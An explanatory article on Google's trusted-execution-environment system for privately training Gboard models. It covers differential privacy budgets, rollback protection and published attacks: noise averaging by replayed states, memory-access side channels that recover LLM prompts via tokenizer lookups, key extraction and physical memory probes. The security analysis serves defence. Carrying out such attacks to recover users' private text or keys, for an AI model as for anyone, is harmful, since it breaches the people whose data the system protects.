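Noise protects a sum only if the program releases the sum once. An operator who could restart the program from an old state many times, with fresh noise each time, could average the noise away, just as repeated decryptions can defeat small smudging noise.

Long training runs sometimes crash, however, so the program has to save its state. After each round, the root can encrypt that state and store it outside the TEE. The key service records which saved state belongs to the latest released result, and the root can release a new result only by updating that record in the same step.

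Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. A new root may continue from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205, because nothing has left the TEE since round 200. It rejects the state from round 199, because resuming from there would let the operator see the round 200 model again with different noise.

The operator might try to erase the record instead. To prevent this, the key service keeps its records and private keys in one database, which exists only in the memory of a group of TEEs. Restarting the whole group would delete the keys along with the records, making the uploads unreadable. But if most of these servers crashed at once, the uploads would presumably become unreadable too.

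### More phones and a smaller privacy budget

Google states the privacy of its models in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of differential privacy that makes it easy to add up the effect of many rounds. A procedure $M$ has a budget of $\rho$ if, for any two data sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one client's data and every $\alpha > 1$,

$$D_\alpha\big(M(X)\,\|\,M(X')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha .$$

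Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the possible outputs differ. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger protection. If one client can change a sum by at most $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, $\rho$ is 0.005 for one round and 0.5 for 100 rounds with independent noise.

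Gboard's training correlates the noise across rounds so that part of it cancels out. This works best when each phone takes part in only a few rounds, spaced far apart. The earlier system had to use phones when they were available, and could only impose a minimum wait, such as six days, before a phone contributed again. The new system stores all the data before training starts, so the program can plan the best schedule.

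| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: data collected | 8.5 million phones in 38 days | 17.8 million uploads in about 6 days |
| English model: most rounds per phone, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between two uses of a phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: relative noise needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English A/B test: privacy budget $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
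| English A/B test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

For the Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available to the earlier system at some point. That system never gave 20.5 million of them a task, and another 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available when few others were, were more likely to be chosen. In the new system, phones do much less computation and uploads rarely fail.

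Both versions of the Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, for a total of 19.5 million contributions. The earlier system used each contributing phone 2.3 times on average, while the new one used each upload about 1.1 times. The six days cover only data collection, so if keys last 30 days, 24 days remain for the training that follows.

The A/B test compared English models on groups of 3.5 million phones. The best new model needed a third of the privacy budget, with no meaningful change in how fast people typed or how often they modified the keyboard's suggestions. Daly and colleagues also write that the new system makes models more accurate, but this test shows only equal usability.

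A third of the zCDP budget does not mean a third of $\varepsilon$. The standard conversion is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to 4.7. In the worst case, one client's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 110, down from about 4,100.

These gains come from planning the schedule, which any operator could do if people trusted it with their raw data. The TEEs are meant to make collecting that data acceptable.

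So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Much larger models might need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster connections between the root and the other machines.

The operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain. Hiding which uploads are sampled would give a smaller privacy budget for the same noise, an effect Apple's two-server proposal also relies on. To do this, Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

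### What phone users still have to trust

The design does defeat several attacks on ordinary secure aggregation. Phones don't receive a model to train, so the operator can't send a sabotaged model to everyone except its target. In distributed differential privacy, fake clients can weaken the noise, but here the program in the TEE adds all of it. A real upload therefore has the full protection of the noise even if every other upload is fake.

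In exchange, users have to trust the chip makers. A manufacturer that certified a false key would let the operator produce an attestation for any program, so Cheu and colleagues assume the manufacturer and the operator are independent and don't collude. The manufacturer's software can also contain mistakes. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), version 1.5 of Intel's trusted firmware has almost 35,000 more lines of code than version 1.0, and earlier reviews found vulnerabilities in both.

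The key service is the most valuable target, because a bug that gave keys to the wrong program could expose every upload in storage. Its code and the log are public, but this helps only if capable people examine them. Ideally, an auditor would read each new policy before phones start uploading under it, since a later objection would not undo the uploads.

Users must also trust the software on their phones, which Google supplies too and which does all the checking in step 2. Outsiders can inspect this software, but Daly and colleagues concede that doing so for the earlier system took "substantial effort".

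### Watching a program's memory accesses

A host that can't read a TEE's memory can still observe which parts of it a program uses. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on AMD's SEV-SNP, using modified host software that marks every 4-kilobyte memory page as missing. Whenever the program needs a page, the processor pauses the program and passes control to the host, revealing which page it needs. By checking which entries the program has pushed out of the processor's cache, the host can narrow the location to 64 bytes.

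Zhang and colleagues tested the open-source code behind Gboard's word discovery. It counts how often each entry occurs, adds noise to every count, and publishes the entries whose noisy count is high enough. Their example attack uses web addresses instead of words. The attacker submits 99 copies of one address and lets in a single real client. If that client submits the same address, the program has one count to process. Otherwise it has two, and the host can see the extra step.

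Google's code produced visibly different traces in such a test. In a simplified version, a classifier told the two cases apart every time. A harder test drew the client's address from 1,000 popular sites, and the attacker could always tell whether it was one of 301 sites of interest. When the attacker tried to name the exact site, the traces closed 44 percent of the gap between the best guess without them and certainty.

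Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects what the program releases, not what the host sees while it runs. Zhang and colleagues added a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at a strong setting. This hid the number of steps in the second stage, but the pattern of memory accesses during counting still exposed the client.

The attack applies to Google's training system in principle, because the system uses SEV-SNP as well as Intel's TDX, and the attacker in *SNPeek* is the operator, whom the system is supposed to keep out. *SNPeek* tested a different program, but language models look up each word in a large table, so a host that saw which rows the training program read could probably work out the words. An independent gateway that hides which phone sent an upload would make it harder to target a particular person.

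Intel's TDX restricts the host more than SEV-SNP does, but Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, still found ways to track a protected program's memory accesses. The host can temporarily block pages through an official function, and it can tell whether a protected address is in the cache by timing access to it. They used these methods to recover people's questions to language models. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of it in a table, and the order of the lookups reveals the text. Reconstructions from a single run were on average 91.5 percent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3.

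All three generations of Intel processors tested were vulnerable. Google's training program would be open to the same attack if it split text into pieces inside an Intel TEE. The Recorder system runs a Gemma 3 model on private transcripts, but it uses AMD processors, where an attacker would need different techniques, such as those in *SNPeek*.

A leak from the key service could do more damage than a leak from the training program. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) used one of the processor's performance counters to recover a private RSA key from an Intel TEE almost without errors, and to read protected memory at 52.6 bits per second. That rate is very slow for stealing text, but a 256-bit key would take about five seconds if the attacker knew where it was in memory. The attack would threaten the key service only if the service ran on Intel hardware and its code contained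 suitable weak spots.

The chip makers leave most of this to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that developers can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidelines inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, with an acceptable slowdown. Doing this for a whole training program is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for general software.

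Google doesn't dispute the problem. Several of its researchers worked on both studies, and Cheu is also first author of the paper on the key service. According to that paper, the system does not yet protect against such leaks, and work on defences is ongoing. The maintainers of the word-discovery code acknowledged the findings in *SNPeek* and said they were strengthening its protection. SafetyCore's cryptographic layer would limit the damage, but it can't be used here because it can only add numbers and the training program has to read the text.

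### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

An attacker with physical access can attack a trusted execution environment (TEE) without compromising the host software. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a processor and its memory. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reported that TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia protect against a compromised operating system but not against cheap physical attacks.

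Such attacks can exploit the fact that SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. AMD plans to hide the encrypted memory from host software on newer processors, but that doesn't stop someone with a probe on the memory itself.

According to CyberInsider, the researchers extracted keys from working services while passing all attestation checks, and impersonated Nvidia processors that customers believed to be protected. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could likewise run a fake key service on an ordinary computer, and phones would accept its encryption keys as genuine.

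Both types of processor in Google's system are vulnerable to this attack. Locked doors and guards make physical attacks difficult for outsiders, but not for a company that runs its own data centres. The promise that even Google can't read the data therefore depends on Google not tampering with its own machines. Software attacks at least require a modified host, whereas a physical probe leaves nothing in the log for auditors to find.

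Intel, AMD and Nvidia learned of TEE.fail between April and August 2025. They acknowledged the findings and were reportedly considering countermeasures. Lagzdin and Ramage of Google give the general caveat that their guarantees are "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". Moving to graphics processors for larger models wouldn't remove the problem, because TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's protection.

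### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Attestation proves what software a machine runs, but not that the client is connected to that machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can let a client check a genuine TEE and then divert the encrypted connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

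The report doesn't mention Google's system, and the attack shouldn't work on uploads from phones in that system. The phones encrypt their data with a key that a chain of signatures links to the key service's attestation, rather than sending it over a live connection to an attested machine. Anyone who diverts an upload gets a file they can't decrypt.

The connection between the root and the other training machines looks more exposed, because the root checks each machine's attestation while opening an encrypted channel to it, then sends it work. Google uses a different protocol from the one Sardar's team studied, so the flaw may not carry over. If it does, readable training data could end up on a machine the attacker controls.

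Mistakes in the surrounding software can also make a valid attestation worthless. Before WhatsApp launched its TEE-based service, the security company Trail of Bits found several flaws that broke its privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the attestation doesn't cover can become a vulnerability. Google's system deliberately lets the operator supply such inputs, in the form of settings and private code, while a program runs, so an auditor of a Google policy should look especially closely at how the program uses them.

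### Clients that audit the server

Google relies on a group of TEEs to track which state is the latest. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) gives part of this job to the clients. Its system keeps conventional federated learning, in which phones compute updates, and uses a single TEE to sum the updates and add noise.

Designs that use secure hardware try to stop the server from repeating a round with different participants, which is particularly dangerous when noise is correlated between rounds. Suppose the sum in round 1 is 17 and the program adds noise of 8, so the server sees 25. In round 2, the program subtracts half of the old noise and adds some new noise. The server fills round 2 with fake clients whose inputs it knows, runs it many times from the same saved state, subtracts the known inputs from each result, and averages what remains.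 The new noise averages out, leaving −4. Since this is minus half the old noise, the server learns that the old noise was 8 and subtracts it from 25 to get 17.

To prevent this, the TEE finishes a round only after randomly chosen clients, the auditors, have checked that the server loaded the right state. A server that presents an old state succeeds only if enough of the auditors are colluding with it. Takagi and Hasegawa put the chance that this check fails at around one in a hundred million for suitable settings. A simplified version with eight auditors, all of whom would have to be corrupt, gives the same probability if a tenth of all clients are corrupt. If the server registered enough fake clients to make up half of the total, it would succeed about once in 256 attempts.

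The clients' extra work is small and doesn't grow with the number of participants. The system can recover from a crash with only one TEE, whereas a replicated service without permanent storage loses its state if most of its machines fail. It also needs less trusted code, which makes its security easier to prove. But phones have to be online for the audit in every round, while phones in Google's system can disconnect after uploading. The auditors also can't tell whether the host is watching the TEE's memory accesses or has attached a probe.

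### Objections from private messaging

The sharpest public criticism of TEEs concerns a different use, AI features in encrypted messaging apps. WhatsApp, for example, can send messages to a TEE for a summary. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (18 September 2026) that sending messages to a TEE conflicts with the basic promise of such apps, that only the people in a conversation can read it. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone.

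*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, published by Tech Policy Press, concludes that trusted execution environments can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers the promises of confidential computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

The objection about powerful operators also applies to Gboard, because Google, like Meta, controls both the servers and the software that checks whether the servers can be trusted. The objection may be stronger here, since Google's earlier system left the training data on the phone. The argument about end-to-end encryption doesn't apply as directly, because a messaging app promises that nobody else will process the messages, while federated learning is meant to learn from everyone's data and release only the noisy result.
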